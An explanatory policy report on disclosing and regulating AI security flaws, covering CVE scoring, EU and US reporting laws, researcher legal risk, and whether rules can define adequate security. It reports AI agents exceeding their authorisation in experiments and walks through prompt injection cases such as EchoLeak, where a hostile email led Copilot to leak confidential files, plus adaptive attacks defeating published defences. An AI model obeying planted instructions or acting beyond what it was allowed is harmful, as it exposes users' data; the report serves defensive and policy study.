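A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can sell it, publish it at once, or report it privately to the company that made the program. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the company receives a private report, reproduces the flaw and writes a patch, and agrees with the researcher on when to publish. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the company cannot keep putting off the fix. Some companies pay rewards, known as bug bounties, partly because criminals pay well for the same information. In *Securing AI*, CSET says these practices, which evolved over 40 years, have often shortened the time between finding a flaw and fixing it.

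A published flaw usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which MITRE runs with US government funding. With that number, a researcher in Tel Aviv and a hospital administrator in Ohio can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. The record normally lists the affected versions, so the administrator can check whether her machines run one of them.

Most records also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can attack over a network, needs a password, or needs the victim to click on something. Other questions cover how much data the attacker could read or change. A formula calculates the score from the answers, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. The score measures how severe the flaw is and does not estimate how likely anyone is to exploit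 it.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak went through this whole process. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, worked out how to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case. The email held disguised instructions that got past Microsoft's filter for such attacks. When an employee later asked Copilot about her work, it read the email along with internal files and put confidential details into its answer, in a form that her own software then sent out without her clicking on anything.

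Aim Labs built a working demonstration of the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published the CVE record and Aim Labs published its research.

Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" under exploitation in the record that GCVE (2025) reproduces. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" describes the product, since only researchers are known to have carried out the attack. The lack of evidence is also a weaker sign that no one was attacked than it would be for a break-in, because the attack was designed to keep Copilot from mentioning the email, and a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

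Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3, which is critical, and NIST scored it at 7.5, which is high. They agreed that an attacker could exploit it over the internet without a password or any action by the victim. But Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the component that contained the flaw, and NIST judged that it didn't. Under the CVSS formula, changing that one answer raises NIST's score to 8.6. The rest of the gap comes from Microsoft's view that the attacker could also alter some data. Both answers about whether the damage spread are defensible, because it isn't obvious whether an assistant and the files it can open are one system or two.

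The process protected customers before the method became public, but ReLeak and other later leaks in the same product showed that it did not fix the underlying weakness. Customers also spent about four months using an assistant that Microsoft knew was vulnerable, and they could have closed off sensitive folders if someone had told them. CSET recommends that disclosures do more to inform users and their security teams, who must manage the risk when the vendor cannot remove it. But more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, and a warning to all of them would soon have reached attackers too.

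### Where CVE and CVSS fit models badly

The version field in EchoLeak's CVE record contains only a dash. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and changes it without giving customers a version number to check. The catalogue's automated tools handle such records poorly. In November 2026, eighteen months after the fix, GCVE still showed a forecast of about a 7% chance of exploitation activity within 30 days, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. An administrator who prioritized flaws by this forecast would have spent time on one that was already fixed and that she could not have fixed herself.

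Adapted models pose the opposite problem, because one record may have to cover many different copies. CSET points out that examining the base model alone is not enough to tell whether a given copy is safe.

Attacks on models also tend to succeed only some of the time. CVSS has a field for whether an attack's complexity is low or high, but none for its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The risk from a given success rate depends on how often the attacker can try. If a hostile email fools an assistant one time in 20 and the attacker sends it to 100 employees, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is over 99%, assuming the attempts are independent. A face check that one mask in 20 can fool is less of a worry if it locks the account after three failures.

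Some flaws affect products from many vendors. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Each affected product can get its own CVE number, but the numbers do not show that the flaws have the same cause. CERT, the US coordination centre, once issued a single notice that attackers can make most machine learning classifiers give wrong answers. The notice was accurate, but there was no patch for administrators to install.

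The catalogue also depends on what companies choose to put in it. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a Copilot flaw the company had already fixed in 2026, and gives the entry's purpose as "further transparency". A competitor that fixes flaws in its cloud assistant without publishing them will have fewer entries and look safer. An insurer that counted CVE entries would charge Microsoft's customers more because Microsoft disclosed more.

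### The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty

The EU now requires some of this information by law. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products once they become aware of it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and, within 72 hours, a notice describing the product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available. The Act's product requirements take effect in December 2027.

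The Act's mention of mitigating measures matters for machine learning because, if only a complete fix counted, an integrator hit by prompt injection might never owe a final report. Removing the assistant's ability to send files could be enough to start the 14-day deadline for that report.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents and submit a final report within a month of the 72-hour notice. The Act's example is an attacker putting malicious code into a company's update channel. Poisoning the data used to train a product's model would probably count too, because the duty covers incidents in development that increase the risk to users.

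Reports go through a single online platform to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines for breaking the reporting duty can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS. However, micro and small enterprises cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The duty makes flaws visible mainly to authorities. The manufacturer has to inform affected users, but its notifications to authorities are confidential, and ENISA lists fixed flaws in a public database only if the manufacturer agrees. The response team that receives a notice can also delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries, for example because a fix is close. Under the detailed rules that Springlex (2026) reproduces, a team that delays for that reason must share the notice if no effective mitigation arrives within 72 hours. Confidentiality makes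 sense because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a thief. But it means insurers and buyers will have to rely mostly on the summary of trends that ENISA must prepare every two years.

### Whether a successful prompt injection counts

Suppose the stranger's email works and the accounting firm's tax records are stolen. Whether the integrator must report this depends first on whether it sold the assistant as an installed add-in or through a browser. According to Commission guidance of July 2026, summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that customers only use remotely is generally outside the Act. The Act covers an installed add-in, along with any remote processing that the integrator designed and the add-in needs. It probably doesn't cover the rented language model, because another company designed it. Larger cloud companies must separately report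 significant incidents under NIS2, the EU's network security directive.

The exclusion of rented models may matter less than it seems. CMS argues that the vulnerability in commercial models typically arises when someone connects the model to emails or documents from outside. On that view, the integrator has a reportable flaw of its own even if the model is excluded.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An assistant that follows strangers' instructions is susceptible. The Act considers a vulnerability actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that someone malicious has used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to this. The stranger was malicious and the firm had not given permission, so the successful attack should count as active exploitation, even though nobody stole a password.

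A failed attempt probably does not trigger the reporting duty. The recitals describe a security breach that has affected someone, so the hostile instructions that Google found on web pages would count only if they worked. The recitals also exempt flaws found through good-faith testing, so EchoLeak would not have required a report even if the duty had applied in 2025. People may voluntarily report such findings and near misses, which are the kind of event researchers find most often, but Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that the platform will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase.

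The meaning of "the vulnerability" is less clear. The more sensible reading is the particular path that the attacker used, because an integrator can describe and close a path within days. Each new path would then need a new report. If the term instead meant the model's general inability to tell instructions from data, an integrator could report that once and argue that every later attack exploits the same flaw.

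The greatest difficulty is that the integrator must know about the attack before it has to report it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, and that the platform does not record that moment. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a customer's complaint or a press report can start the reporting period. But the assistant used permissions it legitimately had, so the leak may look like ordinary work, and an integrator that keeps poor logs may never reach a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting duty alone gives it no reason to look for a leak. From December 2027, the product requirements should help because they include recording relevant activity inside the product.

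The United States takes a different approach. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the EU's term with the American "known exploited" vulnerability, a list of which CISA publishes. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A weakness shared by every language model has no such remedy, so the list can include a particular leak in one assistant but not the underlying weakness.

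### Incident reporting under AI laws

Laws written specifically for AI also require companies to report incidents, but they rarely cover attacks like the one on the accounting firm.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 24 hours for the first warning |
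| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Generally 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

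Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A leak of applicants' files from a hiring tool could fall into the last category, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The mail assistant is probably not high-risk, so its integrator would not have to report the same kind of leak under Article 73. Even for the hiring tool, the reporting duty is unlikely to have much effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

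SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a narrower purpose. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The fourth is theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, but only if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

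The reporting duty would therefore not cover the theft of a leading model if nobody was injured, or an attack that emptied thousands of mailboxes through an assistant, unless the damage reached a catastrophic scale. California's emergency services office receives the reports and publishes only anonymised summaries. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but also targets large developers and severe harm. These laws will produce almost no data on ordinary attacks, though they may suit the dangers their drafters had in mind.

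In Europe the accounting firm itself would usually have to tell its data protection authority about the leak within 72 hours, and breach notification laws in the United States impose similar duties. Such a notice records whose data leaked, but the firm does not have to explain how the assistant came to follow instructions in an email, and a small firm may not know.

### Researchers and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

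Outsiders found EchoLeak, ReLeak and the chain of flaws that Varonis reported, so information about flaws depends heavily on people the companies did not hire. In the United States, these people have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits intentionally causing damage by knowingly sending code or commands. Both are crimes, and a company that has suffered a loss can also sue.

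A crafted input may not involve any forbidden access. A user who sends a picture to an image classifier has permission to send pictures, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. In SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*, Kendra Albert of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic said that such attacks are "much more like playing Go Fish" than like hacking a computer.

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020), Albert and other lawyers and engineers worked through eight types of attack. They imagined a legitimate customer of an online image recognition service whose terms forbade reverse engineering and disruption. At the time, federal courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Some held that breaking a service's terms could be enough, while others required the user to get past a technical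 barrier.

Using an adversarial example was lawful on either reading. Copying the model, or using queries to reveal its training data, was lawful on the narrow reading and possibly unlawful on the broad one. Poisoning was risky everywhere, because corrupting a model very probably counts as damage. Tampering with a model in someone else's repository was ordinary hacking.

The Supreme Court chose a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. A person violates this part of the law by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

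Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted this result and thought it would improve security. A broad law mostly deters the people who would report what they find, because researchers obey terms of service that criminals ignore. The ruling makes it much harder to prosecute someone just for testing a model in a way its terms forbid. But the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put information off limits, and it did not change the rule on damage, so poisoning a live system carries the same legal risk as before.

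Prompt injection can involve authorized or unauthorized access, depending on whose data it exposes. A researcher who plants instructions in her own mailbox and watches her own AI assistant leak her own files has accessed only what she had a right to open. If she sends the same email to a firm's bookkeeper and the bookkeeper's AI assistant sends back the firm's tax records, she has obtained information from folders she had no right to open. She could argue that the assistant opened them, but a court may not accept that argument.

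Existing safe harbours protect researchers only partly. Since May 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. This policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. Companies often promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules of their bug bounties, but a company can exclude attacks it does not want reported and can still close a researcher's account. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for firmer protection against lawsuits and account suspensions.

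Other laws add to the risk. SC Media mentions contract law, trade secrets, and the copyright rules against circumventing digital locks. The copyright rules have an exemption for good-faith security research, but in October 2024 the US government declined to add one for research on bias and other harms in generative AI, largely because it reasoned that the obstacles came from the platforms' own terms and not from copyright law. The recitals of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act only encourage governments to protect researchers from prosecution and civil liability. Belgium has gone further since 2023 by protecting people who promptly report a flaw to its cybersecurity centre and do no more than is needed to prove it exists.

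### Publishing flaws that nobody can fix

Critics of disclosure argue that it makes sense only when a fix exists. With ordinary software, the company writes a patch before the details become public. If a model has no complete patch, publication gives attackers a method that may keep working for years. Prompt injection is especially easy to copy because attackers write it in ordinary language.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that the weakness itself is already known, so silence would mainly keep buyers ignorant. Researchers can sensibly withhold the details of an attack on a particular product, and can usually do so until the company has blocked it, as Aim Labs did. Disclosure after a fix is also safer for hosted products than for ordinary software, where attackers can study a patch and target customers who have not installed it. Microsoft made its change on its own servers, so customers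 had no patch to install.

CSET adds that attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and often fail, so published examples have been more useful as warnings than for carrying out attacks. That argument is reasonable for a sticker that must fool a camera in changing light, but it is less reassuring for AI assistants, because an attacker who can send thousands of emails does not need a high success rate.

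Two things CSET wants also conflict. It wants researchers to describe ways to limit the damage, which rarely helps an attacker. But it also wants them to provide working attacks more often, because each system is different and a security team may have to try an attack to tell whether its own system is vulnerable. Researchers could reduce this conflict by publishing the general method and the precautions, and giving the working attack privately to companies that need to test their products.

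The objection is stronger for models that people download and run themselves, because the developer cannot update or recall the copies. Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in such a model and the trigger that activates it. Publishing the trigger would let anyone attack users who miss the news, but saying nothing would leave every user exposed to whoever planted the backdoor. The researcher can still announce that the model is unsafe and keep the trigger private, which gives users a reason to replace the model without telling new attackers how to exploit the backdoor.

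## Can a rule say what secure enough means?

A regulator who requires security before sale has to decide how secure a product must be, and so does a court that asks whether a company took reasonable care. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act leaves this decision to standards that were still unfinished in 2026. Supporters of pre-market requirements expect engineers to set that level. Many people who prefer existing law or liability doubt that engineers can, because attackers have broken many defences soon after researchers announced them.

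### Defences for image classifiers

By 2017 researchers had published many ways to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, and most had done well in their inventors' own tests. That year Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had just accepted. Seven had the same weakness, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the other partly.

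The weakness concerned the gradient, a calculation that shows an attacker how to change each pixel to push the model towards a wrong answer. The seven defences disrupted this calculation, for example by adding randomness, so the usual attack failed. But images that fooled the model still existed, and the researchers found them by estimating the gradient another way. If a law passed in 2017 had required one of the ten detectors, it would have mandated a defence that was already broken.

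One method held up better, in which developers generate strong adversarial examples throughout training and teach the model to classify them correctly. This gives real protection, but only against the kinds of change used in training, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). A rule could therefore require a classifier to give the right answer as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. An inspector could test that, but the rule would not cover the masks and wigs that fooled ID.me.

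### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers often tested defences for language models only against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, designed adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting round a model's restrictions.

In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the system's response and used the score to improve the next attempt. One version used gradients, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third kept the most successful attacks and varied them. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

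| Type of defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective prompt | Attack success rates above 95% |
| Training (3 defences) | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4 defences) | Uses a separate model to look for attacks | 71% for one defence, above 90% for the others |
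| Secret checks (2 defences) | Runs a hidden test to see whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% for one; the other let attackers substitute their own task with over 80% accuracy |

Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. One of them, Meta SecAlign, trains a model to ignore instructions in outside text. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of office tasks with planted instructions, it let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones.

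These results do not show how often a criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so they allowed the attacks a lot of computing power. They also gave the automated attacks on filters access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a mail assistant would rarely have. Because they tested the defences on different tasks, readers cannot use the table to rank them. However, the contestants had only limited information and still succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. In one set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

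Filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, who may be the most common. But a rule requiring a filter ensures only that the product has one. Similarly, testing can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it will withstand the next attack.

### Whether agents will always be open to attack

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that better defences cannot completely solve this problem. Its example is an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command for a filter to find. Whether an assistant should act on it depends on whether the approval is real.

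Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the world, such as whether someone gave an approval.
2. An agent can verify some of these facts but not all of them.
3. An attacker can sometimes produce the same message that an honest sender would, without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
4. An agent that has the same information in two situations will act with the same probability in both.

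If that probability is *p*, the agent wrongly acts on an attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses an honest request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Making the agent stricter lowers *p*, so it obeys fewer attackers but refuses more honest requests.

The mathematics is correct, and nobody is likely to dispute that agents cannot verify everything. The argument depends mainly on whether an attacker can match an honest message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that this may not be possible in every product, and that better verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, the assistant can check an approval if the company records it in its expenses system. They reply that attackers can invent an endless variety of false contexts, while each kind of verification covers only some of them. This reply is convincing for an agent that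 runs a whole office, but much less so for one with three tools and a narrow job.

The theorem also leaves out how much each mistake costs. Suppose the mail assistant gets 1,000 emailed requests a year to send client records to a new address, and one of them is hostile. Checking each request with the bookkeeper might cost $2 of her time, or $2,000 in total, while a leak costs $50,000, so the assistant should check every time. If the requests are only to confirm a meeting, a mistake costs very little and the assistant can reply without checking. So the argument rules out a law that demands perfect resistance with no loss of usefulness, but a law could still require verification before a short list of dangerous actions.

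Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Another model wrote emails that falsely suggested the assistant had permission to reply, and revised them after each failure. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attack worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. However, an attack counted as a success if the assistant sent any email, even a harmless acknowledgement. The assistant also had instructions not to ask the user before sending, which removed the most obvious safeguard. The experiment is good evidence that an agent with no way to verify a claim can be persuaded to exceed its instructions, but weaker evidence about an agent that has to get approval before it releases a file.

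### Defences that make agents less useful

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that a defence can make an agent's judgement worse. They compared Meta SecAlign, the defended model, with the model it was built from. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed that the assistant was authorised to reply, the original model replied 54% of the time and Meta SecAlign replied 88% of the time. In a separate test, both models refused to carry out planted instructions, but the original model warned the user about 90% of them and Meta SecAlign warned the user about 55%.

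*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and tested eight defences. None was secure, useful and fast at once. Defences that worked on the text were quick but failed against sophisticated attacks. Those that restricted the agent's actions could enforce firm limits, but they often cost up to three times as much to run or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

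Wang and colleagues think earlier tests overlooked this problem because the user's request usually contained everything the agent needed. A defence can ignore outside text without hurting performance on such a task. But that defence fails when the bookkeeper says, "Send the invoice if the client has accepted our terms", because the assistant has to read the client's email to know whether to send it. Eight defences are a small sample, and the review covers papers only up to October 2025, so a defence with all three qualities may still be possible.

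### Attack success rates in autumn 2026

Developers now report much lower attack success rates for their newest models, often in system cards, which are reports on pre-release tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most others.

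These figures come from a test by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It collected the attacks in public contests and chose ones that worked on several models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants had not targeted, because attacks tailored to a particular model make that model look worse than the others. Fable 5.1 therefore faced attacks written for other models. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also runs adaptive tests.

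In about 23% of the test runs, a safety filter passed the request to an older model, which answered instead of Fable 5.1. This made little difference to the success rate, but it shows that the test measured a product as well as a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did at least as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the card.

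On 7 October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had scored 97.13% for resisting indirect prompt injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Fable 5.1 failed on 0.1% of single attempts, but the two companies did not report results from the same test, so these figures are little evidence that GPT-6 Sol fails about 29 times as often.

Even for one model, the success rate of attacks depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed every time in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

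Companies also count successes in different ways. In an earlier test of a browser agent, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with its improved safeguards. With 30 environments, for example, that would be 42 successes in 3,000 attempts. The percentage would be the same whether all 42 happened in one badly protected environment or the attacker succeeded at least once in all 30.

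A score of zero can also mislead. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of the automatic safety checks in its coding tool, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. With no successes in 720 independent runs, a statistician could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like the ones in the test, and Rehberger's was different.

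### Why a low rate may still be unsafe

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With a success rate of 1%, the chance after 100 attempts is 1 − (0.99)^100, or about 63%. With a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to reach about the same chance, and a criminal can make that many by sending one email to each of 1,000 firms.

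Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that model worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual figures are probably lower because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios, so further attempts there achieve little.

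When an attacker targets many firms, the same dependence can make the damage worse. An email that fools one copy of the mail assistant will probably fool other copies with the same settings. If 1% of hostile emails work on every copy and the rest work on none, a criminal who sends one email to 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of stealing anything, but a successful email causes 1,000 leaks. The average number of leaks is the same as if the attempts were independent, but the risk would be much harder to insure.

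A court or regulator also can't work out how likely a leak is from a success rate alone, because the likelihood depends on how often people attack. If each firm receives one hostile email a year and 0.1% of them work, the yearly chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000, the figure used earlier to illustrate the FTC's unfairness test. If each firm receives 100, the chance is nearly 10%. Developers can measure the success rate, but nobody has good figures for the number of attempts. Anthropic also notes that real attackers usually don't know exactly how a product is set up, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

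### A score on a test

The simplest rule would set a limit, such as an attack success rate below 3% after fifteen attempts on a named test. An inspector could check compliance by rerunning the test, and a small company would know exactly what it had to achieve.

A rule that caps the attack success rate would become outdated sooner than one that requires a process or limits what the system may touch. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that model's attack success rate on the Gray Swan test as 2.0% after fifteen attempts. Anthropic's September system card reported it as 4.8%, after the company had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported. Anthropic may also have changed how it ran the model, since some requests now went to an older one. Either way, Opus 5 would have met a 3% limit when it came out and failed it soon afterwards.

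If the regulator never updates the test, the score stops being very informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests could no longer measure improvement. A new test can reveal weaknesses that older ones miss. The security vendor PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one to record successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to advertise this, but if it is right, that model would have received a perfect score under a rule based on any other benchmark.

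A regulator could use adaptive attackers instead of a fixed test. The result would then depend on who the attackers were and how long they had, so two honest inspectors could give the same product different scores. A company that chose its own testers would also have a reason to choose weak ones.

### A required process

A rule could specify how companies must look for weaknesses instead of requiring a score. For example, it could require an integrator to hire independent testers, tell them how its defences work, give them a minimum amount of time, and record what it did about each weakness they found. Nasr and colleagues recommend much the same approach to developers, including testing by human attackers who know the details of every defence.

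Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a more complete process with six phases, from specifying an agent to monitoring it in use. Each phase produces evidence and ends with a risk-based decision about whether to continue. They would demand more of an agent that manages financial accounts than of one that schedules meetings. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the process leads to safer products.

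An inspector can easily check that a company hired testers, gave them enough time and responded to their findings, but it is much harder to tell from the records whether the product is secure. A process rule also lets a company accept a serious risk and sell the product anyway, which is the same loophole as in Comiter's compliance programme.

This kind of rule stays useful longer than a score because testers can use whatever attacks exist at the time. It can also make scores more useful if it requires every company to report how many attempts its attackers had, whether they adapted to the defences, which safeguards were on, and how many ordinary tasks the product still completed. Buyers could then compare figures like OpenAI's 97.13% and Anthropic's 0.1%, or at least see why the two aren't comparable.

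### Limits on what the system may touch

Regulators could instead assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and write a rule that requires limits on what happens next. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, sets such limits. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the design, explains how it works. One language model sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a plan as a short program. A separate model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, carries out the plan.

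When the bookkeeper asks for a summary of her mail, the plan is to fetch the new messages, summarise them and show her the result. The stranger's email can make the summary wrong, but it cannot add a step that searches the client folders or sends a file.

Separating the models in this way is not enough when the plan legitimately involves sending something. Suppose the bookkeeper says, "Send Anna the file she asked for." The assistant has to read Anna's email to find out which file she wants, and an attacker could alter the file name or the address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before the interpreter uses a tool, a short piece of code called a policy checks this information and allows or blocks the action. A policy could prevent the assistant from sending any client's file to an address found in an email.

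CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest". Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The loss is probably greater in real offices, because Wang and colleagues' criticism of earlier tests seems to apply to AgentDojo too. An agent that never lets outside text influence its plan would ignore a genuine approval from the head of department. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning.

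An inspector could check a design rule more reliably than a score or a process. She could read the policies, list the assistant's tools and try each forbidden action herself. She would not need to invent the cleverest possible attack email, because the interpreter applies the same policy whatever the email says. But she would have to check every way data could leave the system. The ReLeak attacks on Microsoft's assistant worked without making it send an email, so a rule that only prohibited sending email would not have stopped them.

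Telling the model about the limit is less reliable than enforcing it with separate software. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one, with no attacker trying to deceive them. GPT-5.2 sent an unauthorised message to an outsider in 65% of cases, but in only 12% when the instructions required approval for outside messages. Two other models stopped making the mistake entirely. Requiring the user's approval can lead to what Syed and colleagues call approval fatigue. A bookkeeper who has to approve 30 messages a day may soon stop reading them.

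Design rules last longer than scores because they don't depend on a list of attacks, but they become outdated when products gain new abilities. Once agents can make payments, for example, a ban on sending files while reading outside mail would not stop an attacker from making an agent pay a false invoice. Lawmakers could write a broader rule that text from strangers may never determine where private data or money goes. This rule would last longer, but inspectors would have to interpret it for each product, and it would prohibit some agents that people want to use.

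Limits of this kind are also less helpful for systems that only make judgements. A face check has no tools to take away, although its designer can lock an account after several failures or have a person confirm large payments. When a hiring tool gives a dishonest candidate the top score, or a car misreads a road sign at speed, the mistake can cause harm directly. If no second sensor or human check can catch it in time, a regulator has to rely on scores and required testing, despite their weaknesses.

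## Who can prevent the harm at least cost?

A rule against letting strangers' text control where client files are sent has to specify who must comply, and a court that awards damages has to decide who pays them. The developer, the integrator, the accounting firm and the bookkeeper could each have helped prevent the leak, but at very different costs. Many legal economists would assign the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

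### Two economic tests

Learned Hand set out his formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo while its attendant was ashore. Hand asked whether keeping someone aboard would have cost the owner less than the expected loss (the probability of harm, P, times its size, L). The formula tests one precaution by one party, and a judge needs at least a rough figure for each term to apply it.

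In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, which means tolerating accidents that would cost more to prevent than to allow. The law would place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider" and let that party decide whether and how to prevent it. A judge would have to identify the right party but not calculate the probability of an accident. This helps with prompt injection, because the integrator can estimate how often its product leaks much better than a judge can.

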